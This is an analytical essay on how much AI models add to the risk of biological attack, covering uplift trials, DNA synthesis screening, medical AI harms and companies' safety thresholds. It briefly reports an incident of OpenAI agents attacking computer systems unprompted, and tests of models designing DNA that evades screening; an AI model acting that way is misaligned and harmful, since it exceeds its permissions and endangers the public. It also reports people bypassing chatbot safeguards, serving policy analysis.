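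Readers cannot check either side's claims, because the newspaper rightly withheld the details. The newspaper was also suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, and the companies had products to defend. The seven outside experts who saw the transcripts are therefore the best guide. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the chats could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

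Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could use a chatbot's advice to build a virus. He compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he too was concerned about experts using AI. The transcripts are better evidence of danger from experts than from Amodei's loner. They show that models would give alarming answers, but not that anyone could act on them, and controlled trials have found that the models help novices little or not at all.

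Three months before Sanderford's reply, Amodei had written that models were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a general scientific education produce a bioweapon. He meant models without safeguards, whereas Esvelt was using products that had them, so the two statements are consistent only if the safeguards work. The New York Times used a standard method of bypassing such safeguards and persuaded ChatGPT to discuss the virus from the White House demonstration.

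In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which it had stopped people from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, meaning research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Anthropic said the cases showed researchers linked to "state actors of concern" evading its access controls. Bettelheim and Owens report that it did not claim the cases showed an imminent threat from Claude.

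*Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) collects reactions from several scientists who were unimpressed. The virologist Kristian Andersen called many of the examples "just basic research" with frightening names, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thought the effect on present risk was modest. The virologist Angela Rasmussen accused AI companies of promoting "imaginary bioweapons" to avoid scrutiny of their own products. She thinks they want to escape regulation, whereas David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking it.

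### Who pays for a mistake

A company that drops its safeguards saves money at once, while a biological attack would harm people all over the world who never used its product. Economists call such harm a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Amodei says the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect and block answers about bioweapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. A competitor can save that money by omitting them, so he doubts voluntary restraint will last and expects governments may have to act. A university team that puts a biological model online similarly gets the credit and bears almost none of the risk.

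Amodei also thinks good practice can spread without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described asking new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He still wants legislation because he thinks the commercial pressure in the other direction is real.

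The same reasoning applies to refusals. A company that blocks a legitimate researcher loses a little revenue, while most of the harm falls on patients whose treatment is delayed. AI companies are therefore badly placed to weigh medical benefit against catastrophic risk, whether they lean towards caution or openness. Andersen objects to a company such as Anthropic having the power to decide for itself that a line of research is dangerous and "just shut it down".

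In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make serious harm more likely. But he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The argument from external cost is a good one for public rules, but it does not show how strict they should be.

### What a disaster does to a field

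Even people who care mainly about cures might want caution, because one AI-assisted attack could turn the public and regulators against medical AI. Amodei came close to this argument in a video for investors in November 2026. He predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, and said the company that handled the risks well would have society's "license to operate". Reece (2026) quotes the passage in a blog post, *Disease relics*, and calls it the most compelling justification he has seen for Anthropic's approach. But he suspects that too much gloom will make people distrust every AI company.

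Gene therapy is the best-known example of a medical field set back by a disaster. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with an engineered virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted the university's gene therapy trials. It found that the team had treated Gelsinger although a blood test made him ineligible, and had not properly reported side effects in earlier volunteers. The lead researcher and the university also had stakes in a company that could profit from the work. Other institutions suspended trials, and investors lost interest. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017.

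Gelsinger's death does not account for all of those 18 years. Early treatments often failed, and from 2002 the therapy caused leukaemia in several children in a French trial that had successfully treated a severe immune disorder. Scientists also continued their research and developed safer viruses for delivering genes. A laboratory run by James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania trial, found one that was used in a later approved treatment.

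The precedent supports stricter adherence to safety protocols. Had the Pennsylvania team followed its own protocol, Gelsinger might have lived and the field might have avoided a crisis, without anyone withholding gene therapy from other researchers. He also died from the treatment itself, whereas a bioweapon attack would be a crime by an outsider. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens but also greatly increased spending on biodefence research, so a deliberate attack does not necessarily reduce funding for related science.

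Even exaggerated fear can slow a technology. Amodei himself lists nuclear power among the technologies whose benefits regulation or "misplaced fears" have reduced. Anyone who uses the setback argument therefore has to show that warnings about AI reduce the chance of a damaging attack enough to outweigh the distrust they create.

### The cures Amodei expects

Amodei expects more from AI in medicine than many who accuse him of alarmism. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecasts that "powerful AI" could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He uses the term for systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and can work on their own for weeks. He expects these systems to eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. He thinks even faster progress is unlikely because experiments on cells, animals and people take time,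 and he admits that many details of his forecast will almost certainly prove wrong.

These hopes deserve the same suspicion as the warnings. ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be* notes that the essay came out while Anthropic was seeking funding. EconoTimes's *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reports that the 2026 forecast about four diseases came from Anthropic's roadshow video for its share sale.

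The hopes and fears about AI in biology both assume that AI will be able to do most of what a biologist does. Someone who thinks slow laboratory work will hold back attackers should expect it to hold back cures as well. But cures and attacks may not arrive at the same time. Cures have to pass clinical trials, which could delay them, while a lone attacker would have to work without a drug company's laboratories and staff.

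In June 2026, Amodei proposed strict tests for AI models and faster approval for medicines. These policies are also compatible, at least in principle. They work well together for a finished drug, but less well when the AI model is a research tool, because restricting the model then slows research on new medicines, as the biology filters on Fable 5 did.

Amodei's position on the pace of AI has also changed. In January 2026, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September, he was calling on the industry to slow down. His two reasons were AI's growing role in building its own successors and an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being told to. Neither reason has much to do with biology, but a general slowdown would also delay medical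 research.

In November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that careful choices can make the risks very small, so people can have both the benefits and safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this outcome instead of arguing for it. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two to make AI safe could greatly reduce the danger. But if his 2024 forecast is right, powerful AI would deliver about a decade's worth of ordinary medical progress each year, and the wait would seriously harm patients.

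## Two positions that reject the choice

People who are alarmed about AI in biology and their critics mostly argue over whether to give up some medical progress for protection against catastrophe. Two other groups reject this choice. One holds that physical and public-health defences could remove most of the danger while barely affecting medical AI. The other holds that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from patients whom medical AI already harms.

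### Defences outside the model

Even with a chatbot's help, an attacker still has to make and spread an organism or toxin, and the number of deaths then depends on how quickly doctors notice and what protection they can offer. Defenders can act at each of these points without knowing whether the attacker used AI. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of worthwhile measures against biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis, the Georgetown researcher who doubts that skill creates motive, agreed, and thinks filling basic gaps in biodefence would bring "the most bang for our buck".

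Synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA check orders and customers, usually comes first on the list. The list also includes disease surveillance, such as testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material, and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly. Clean indoor air gets less attention. Filters, ventilation and some kinds of ultraviolet light remove or disable many species of airborne germs, so they can protect a building before anyone has identified the germ.

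Most of these measures would also help in a natural influenza pandemic or after a laboratory accident, so a government can justify them without first settling how much AI adds to the danger, and the money is not wasted if no attack comes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. They grouped defences by whether they act on AI models, act on suppliers such as DNA companies, or detect and respond to an outbreak. They found measures outside the model, especially screening, the most actionable at present. But they called model safeguards and access controls "necessary but insufficient", and the federation's policy options include tiered access to AI with biological abilities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the work.

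Manheim also suggests that developers keep the microbiology of infectious disease entirely out of general-purpose models' training data. He accepts that this would make the models less useful for some research and suspects the loss is worth it, though a doctor treating a puzzling infection might disagree.

RAND proposed a similar mixture in August 2026. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes RAND's nine measures, which include limits on some of the openly available biological tools and data that now contribute to medical advances. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's proposal, thinks AI has not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds, but wants only legitimate scientists to have the data an attacker could most easily misuse. So people who favour layered defence would spare clinical AI, but many would still restrict biological and general-purpose models.

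### How synthesis screening works

A laboratory that needs a stretch of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Before shipping, companies that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A company can still fill an order that matches, because vaccine researchers order such sequences too, but it should first find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends that anyone who later passes on DNA containing a sequence of concern check the recipient and keep a record.

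Screening is attractive because it happens when a digital design becomes physical. Scientists showed why this step matters in 2017, when they built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from DNA that cost about $100,000.

In April 2024, the Biden White House issued a screening framework for federally funded researchers that relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, but the deadline passed without one. In early 2026, Transformer found that nobody in the United States was required to screen.

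The White House finally issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

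The main advance is in verification. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening tools and test the tools against them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

But the policy applies only to people who take federal research money. A privately funded laboratory, a company or a person at home can still buy from a seller that does no screening. A future president can also revise the policy without congressional approval.

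Congress could close the gap with a law. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell's summary, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, describes a January 2026 bill that would have the Commerce Department require DNA sellers to screen orders and customers. Its sponsors are Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The House also has a bipartisan bill. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

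Few measures in this debate have such broad support. AI sceptics and the heads of the major AI companies jointly called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, which HEAL Security reposted. Large DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, back the Senate bill. Both industries have something to gain. DNA companies that already screen compete with rivals that avoid the expense, and a duty on DNA sellers costs AI companies nothing. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum partly to industry support but also warns of regulatory capture.

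Alarm about AI probably helped too, since officials and campaigners have presented screening as a safeguard against AI misuse. If so, framing AI as a catastrophic risk drew attention to a physical defence rather than away from it.

### What the layers leave open

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes scientists who welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but listed several weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer who gave chatbot transcripts to The New York Times, thinks a determined attacker could work around the 50-nucleotide threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy has no force abroad and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. She adds that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

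Even campaigners for screening do not expect every supplier to screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting both targets would still leave some suppliers that let dangerous orders through, so they also want policies and disclosures that keep attackers unsure which suppliers those are.

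Customer checks are also least effective against the people many biosecurity specialists fear most. A skilled scientist at a respected institute has a legitimate reason to buy pathogen DNA, and a government can make its own. The researchers Anthropic linked to "state actors of concern" in September 2026 might well have passed them.

AI could weaken screening too. In early 2026, Anthropic reported testing whether its models could design DNA that assembled correctly and escaped screening. Each model could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. Developers have since released more capable models. If one of them can do both, screening will depend partly on that model's safeguards, so screening and safeguards will no longer be alternatives.

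Surveillance, vaccines and clean air do not depend on catching the attacker, but they have limits. BioWatch, an American programme for detecting the release of biological agents in cities, has repeatedly mistaken natural microbes for weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that these false alarms undermined trust in it. Disease surveillance often detects an outbreak only after people have been infected. Vaccines take time to make, and neither vaccines nor outbreak warnings do much against a toxin that kills its victims in one place on one day.

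Some advocates answer that good preparation also discourages attacks, because an attacker who expects a quick recovery has less to gain. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) build a national strategy around this idea in *Deterrence by Resilience*, and RAND also treats public-health preparedness as deterrence. The reasoning applies better to a government or an organised group with a political aim than to Amodei's loner, who may be satisfied with any number of deaths.

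### AI as part of the defence

AI companies say their models could speed up the later layers. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes giving trusted institutions, such as public-health agencies and national laboratories, access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research introduced in April 2026. Scientists would use it to develop vaccines and treatments, interpret early signs of an outbreak, design diagnostic tests and plan responses. The company also mentions clean-air technology and better respirators, and promises to measure the misuse its models might enable and the protection they provide.

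OpenAI writes that "preparedness and progress are not opposing goals", and a model that speeds up vaccine research does serve both. But OpenAI's plan also relies on restriction. Only approved users get the stronger abilities. OpenAI can monitor these users and withdraw their access, and it forbids them to use the model for dangerous gain-of-function research. A small laboratory with a promising idea but no recognised institution behind it might have to wait.

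The plan also promotes an OpenAI product, GPT-Rosalind, and any agency that builds its outbreak response around the model becomes dependent on the company. The plan contains no budget or deadlines, and no evidence yet that the model has shortened the response to an outbreak. OpenAI acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, factories and hospitals, and asks governments to pay for much of this infrastructure.

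The US government has recently been cutting such capacity. Transformer reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the health department's staff in 2025 and greatly reduced its agencies' ability to fund research, trace disease and distribute vaccines. That August the department also began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can adapt this type of vaccine quickly to a new virus. Screening has fared better, perhaps because sellers and buyers bear most of the cost. But NIST has a lot of work to do on it in a short time, and Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the policy real progress, says its funding is uncertain.

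The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US biosecurity system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. This evidence weakens the case for relaxing safeguards on AI models now, since those safeguards already exist and many of the alternatives do not. It does not show that physical defences would fail if governments paid for them.

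### The harms that medical AI does already

People who put present harms first begin with patients whom software has failed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting the error would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from about 18 to 47 percent.

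Wrong answers can come from how people use a system as well as from the system itself. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave almost 1,300 people invented medical cases. The chatbots on their own identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who used the same chatbots identified one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Newer models may do better, but the gap shows why a high test score is poor evidence of safe advice.

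Privacy and insurance raise other problems. A patient who describes symptoms to a consumer chatbot generally lacks the legal protection that covers the same conversation with a doctor. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, an American insurer, claiming that it had used an algorithm to cut off care that the patients' doctors thought necessary. The company denied that the tool made coverage decisions. The families said that more than 90 percent of appeals against such denials succeeded, but very few patients appeal, so that figure may not describe denials in general.

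The complaint that talk of catastrophe is to blame for these harms comes mainly from AI ethics, not from the medical researchers who measured them. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made it in an August 2023 *Scientific American* essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which names health care among the fields where AI already enables discrimination. A *Nature* editorial that June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that such talk suits technology companies and hinders regulation of existing harms.

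In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that concern about AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has obscured the use of AI in military surveillance and targeting. That is a present harm, though not a medical one. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether predictions of doom are accurate, a sales pitch, or a distraction from AI companies' wealth, power and use of natural resources. She guesses that the answer is somewhere in the middle.

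### Two opposite complaints about distraction

Cremieux's guest complains that alarm leads to lost medical benefits, as do Lu and Lewis, but the guest wants fewer restrictions on biological research, while Lu and Lewis want more public investment in it. People who prioritize present harms want more control over products already on sale, such as tests on different groups of patients, limits on the use of medical records, and a human decision before an insurer refuses care. A legislator who hears only that talk of catastrophe is a distraction therefore cannot tell whether to loosen or tighten the rules.

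Both complaints could be right if they concern different tools. A government might make it easier for scientists to use biological models and harder for insurers to automate denials of coverage. The complaints conflict most over general-purpose chatbots that answer patients' questions, because one side considers each refusal to answer a lost benefit, while the other considers some of the answers dangerous.

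Attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another, since alarm about bioweapons may make people take AI's other effects more seriously. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for tests of weapons risks and also required the health department to start tracking harm from AI used in medical care. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, warn that quarrels between people focused on short-term risks and those focused on long-term risks could leave both kinds uncontrolled.

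Experiments have tested whether readers have only a fixed amount of concern, but staff time and budgets are limited even if concern isn't. The US health department responds to outbreaks and, through the FDA, checks medical AI. Its 2025 layoffs left fewer staff for both jobs and had no obvious connection with how people talked about AI.

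## How much AI adds to the danger of a biological attack

People who put catastrophe first and people who think alarm harms patients disagree first about how much more likely AI makes a successful biological attack, and then about policy. Attacks are too rare for researchers to measure this directly, so they measure uplift, which is how much AI helps people with part of the work, and then try to judge how much that would help an attacker.

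### From quiz questions to the laboratory

They use four main kinds of test. The tests lower in the table cost more and more closely resemble what an attacker would have to do.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether a model knows the biology | Whether a person could use the knowledge |
| Troubleshooting questions written by experts | Whether a model can work out why an experiment failed | Whether a novice would know what to ask, or notice a wrong answer |
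| Planning exercises | Whether people write better plans with a model than without one | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people with a model complete real procedures more often | Whether they could obtain materials, escape notice and spread an agent |

A low score on the knowledge questions would be reassuring, since a model that cannot answer questions about virology cannot teach it, but a high score shows only that the model removes one obstacle to an attack.

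Peppin and colleagues published the final version of their sceptical review in June 2025, when almost all the evidence on uplift came from planning exercises. They listed four. The 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could not measure uplift because it had no group that worked with the internet alone. RAND compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, using 45 participants, and OpenAI did the same with 100, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Neither found a statistically significant gain. The fourth was Anthropic's study of Claude 3, which was reported in little detail. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies.

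The review found no study that linked better information to the later steps of an attack, little research on whether a model could rescue a failing experiment, and no public experiments on using AI to misuse automated laboratories. Researchers have since filled some of these gaps.

### Models that outscore virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025, measures the ability to troubleshoot practical laboratory problems. Virologists wrote the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists on the test in April 2025.

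Models that anyone can download now do much better than the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, gives scores for 13 such models on the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version. Experts got 21.1 percent right, Reflection's own Beam got 52 percent, and the best model, GLM-5.2, got 56.4 percent. All 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent on another SecureBio test, which covers laboratory work with human pathogens that might serve as weapons. A score of 31 percent on that test beats the median expert.

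These scores are easy to misread because an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. Virologists who fail four questions in five still run successful experiments, because they can look at the result and try again. A model that scores 56 percent gives flawed answers to nearly half the questions, and although an expert might notice the flaws, a beginner would probably follow the advice.

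In other tests, the model does the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) set three laboratory-design tasks for AI agents, models that can run software and, for some tasks, search the web. Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience had up to five hours for each of the same tasks. Every agent tested beat the median biologist on all three, although the agents were weakest where no published procedure existed. In a separate experiment in the paper, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and a person passed error messages back to the model. The robot assembled ordinary test DNA correctly in all three attempts.

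That partly fills the gap on automated laboratories. If robots become common, attackers' lack of manual skill will protect people less than it does now. However, this robot carried out only one standard step, using materials that someone had already bought and set out.

### Better plans

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a different result from the earlier planning studies. In its trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. People with the Claude 4 models, particularly Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that would have caused the plan to fail.

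The most likely reason for the change is that the models had improved, as Anthropic says. But the company was testing its own product, and the improved plans may still have been bad. A year later, Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company said its 2025 evaluations showed that those older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research.

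Reflection AI ran a smaller exercise before it released Beam. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already rebuilt. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Seventeen scored zero. Beam's users averaged 0.4 and Kimi's averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85 percent of that group's total.

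Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The exercise cannot support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using only the internet. The average result is also a poor guide to the danger from a rare individual. If one untrained person in twenty can produce a fairly good plan in an afternoon, that matters more than the seventeen who failed. However, only one expert graded the plan and nobody tried to carry it out, so its score of 56 proves little by itself, though it is a reason to run a larger trial.

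### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well people could do hands-on biology work. Their trial is the largest of its kind. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

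The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

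Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6 percent), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet-only group's, which is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

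The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A model that pooled the evidence from all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves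 less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have an interest in the result, helped pay for the trial. The trial was registered in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI, which limits how much the funding could have influenced the findings.

The trial also bears on the belief that "tacit knowledge", the skill that people learn by watching and doing, keeps amateurs from making biological weapons. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. It found no uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, and the company suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many thought. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that it is a large obstacle at some steps and hardly any at others. People did better than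 expected at growing cells, even without AI, but assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected.

### What the result means for newer models

People who doubt the danger often cite this trial, and it does support the claim that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent virus-makers in eight weeks. Its implications for the models of late 2026 are less clear.

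Some of the failures that Hong and colleagues recorded look fixable. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the chatbots often gave them wrong sequences and wrong materials. Less than a year later, one of the agents tested by Liu and colleagues made no errors in a related design task. The 2025 participants also used the tools poorly. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although an adviser would want to see a picture of sick cells. People are getting more practised with chatbots. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

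The models of mid-2025 already outscored virologists on written tests, but this did not carry over to the laboratory, so higher scores since then are weak evidence that the gap between test scores and laboratory results has closed. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how a procedure should look. A more capable chatbot may still be less helpful than video if it answers mostly in text.

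Forecasters expect slow progress. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that people who had seen the result predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These predictions give limited comfort because earlier forecasts were wrong in both directions. Before the result came out, the median respondent expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, and the virologists, who know the work best, expected 40 percent. Both overestimated what novices could do with AI. The 46 experts who did not expect AI to match top virology teams until after 2030 underestimated the models.

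The 2025 result is best treated as a baseline that only a new trial can update. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Several of the gaps that Peppin and colleagues identified are now smaller, but the largest remains. No trial shows whether AI helps someone set up a laboratory, obtain what they need without attracting attention, and carry a project through to the end. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks, so their trial did not test this.

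### Why novices and trained people need separate tests

The same chatbot might help a trained biologist a great deal and a novice hardly at all, because they lack different things. A novice cannot handle the equipment, doesn't know which questions to ask, and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A trained biologist can do all of this, but may be short of time or ignorant of a neighbouring specialty. An average of the chatbot's effect across both groups would therefore not describe either one accurately.

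Uplift to novices and uplift to trained people also pose different threats. Peppin and colleagues cite some estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Uplift to novices would enlarge that group, and would matter most if it added people with a motive to attack, which trained biologists seldom have. Uplift to trained people would let the existing group do more, perhaps including things that nobody can do now. A trial of undergraduates does not measure how much AI helps trained people.

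There is less evidence on trained people, but it suggests larger effects. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for biologists with doctorates and 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In early 2025 OpenAI judged that its "deep research" tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In Anthropic's 2026 planning trials, people with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. That gain was significant, although even the best plan was not fully workable.

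All of this is still planning on paper. Governments would learn more from a counterpart to the 153-person trial, with trained biologists in a real laboratory, than from another round of test questions. It need not involve anything dangerous, since the 2025 trial used a virus from gene therapy. But experts are expensive to hire for two months, and there are far fewer of them than students.

### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

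The users in the five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 appear to have been trained scientists. The cases come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of them involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases. Two scientists or groups wanted help with funding applications, one for altering the chikungunya virus and the other for altering viruses in the family that includes smallpox. Another user spent weeks on adapting H5N1 bird flu to spread between people. The other two cases involved toxins, and the scientist in one of them described the work as a search for painkillers and antidepressants.

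Volz reports that Anthropic could not determine whether any of this research was legitimate, and banned the accounts because missing a real threat could do so much harm. The company thought the chikungunya work was meant for a military research institute. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, went further than Anthropic's finding, calling the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI.

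Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that every pathogen involved already threatens public health somewhere, and that armies, including America's, study such diseases to protect their troops. The users had disguised their location or purpose, which Koblentz said might point to a secret programme, or to scientists in blocked countries who wanted the best tools for their careers. Deciding between these explanations would take evidence that a chatbot company does not have, such as a researcher's publications and an institute's funding. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

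The cases are good evidence of demand, because skilled people with institutional backing went to some trouble to use Claude for sensitive work. But nobody knows how much further the researchers got with Claude than they would have without it, so the cases are poor evidence of uplift. Help with writing a grant application is also very different from help with lab experiments. When Claude refused a request in the chikungunya case, the group took the request to another model with weaker safeguards. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say whether that model answered.

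### Where the companies draw their lines

AI companies turn test results into decisions by setting thresholds, levels of ability or risk that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers weapons that already exist, which Anthropic calls "non-novel" in a risk report, and the higher one covers new weapons.

This division roughly matches the one between novices and trained people. The stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 were a precaution against helping people with basic scientific backgrounds, who might hope to copy a known weapon. Someone who cannot make a known virus is unlikely to make a new one, so the higher threshold mainly concerns experts and states.

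In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. This is consistent with its August warning that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, because a model may help a great deal with a known agent and still be unable to design a new one. The warning goes beyond what any published laboratory trial has shown, and both it and the November judgement rest on the company's own assessments. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

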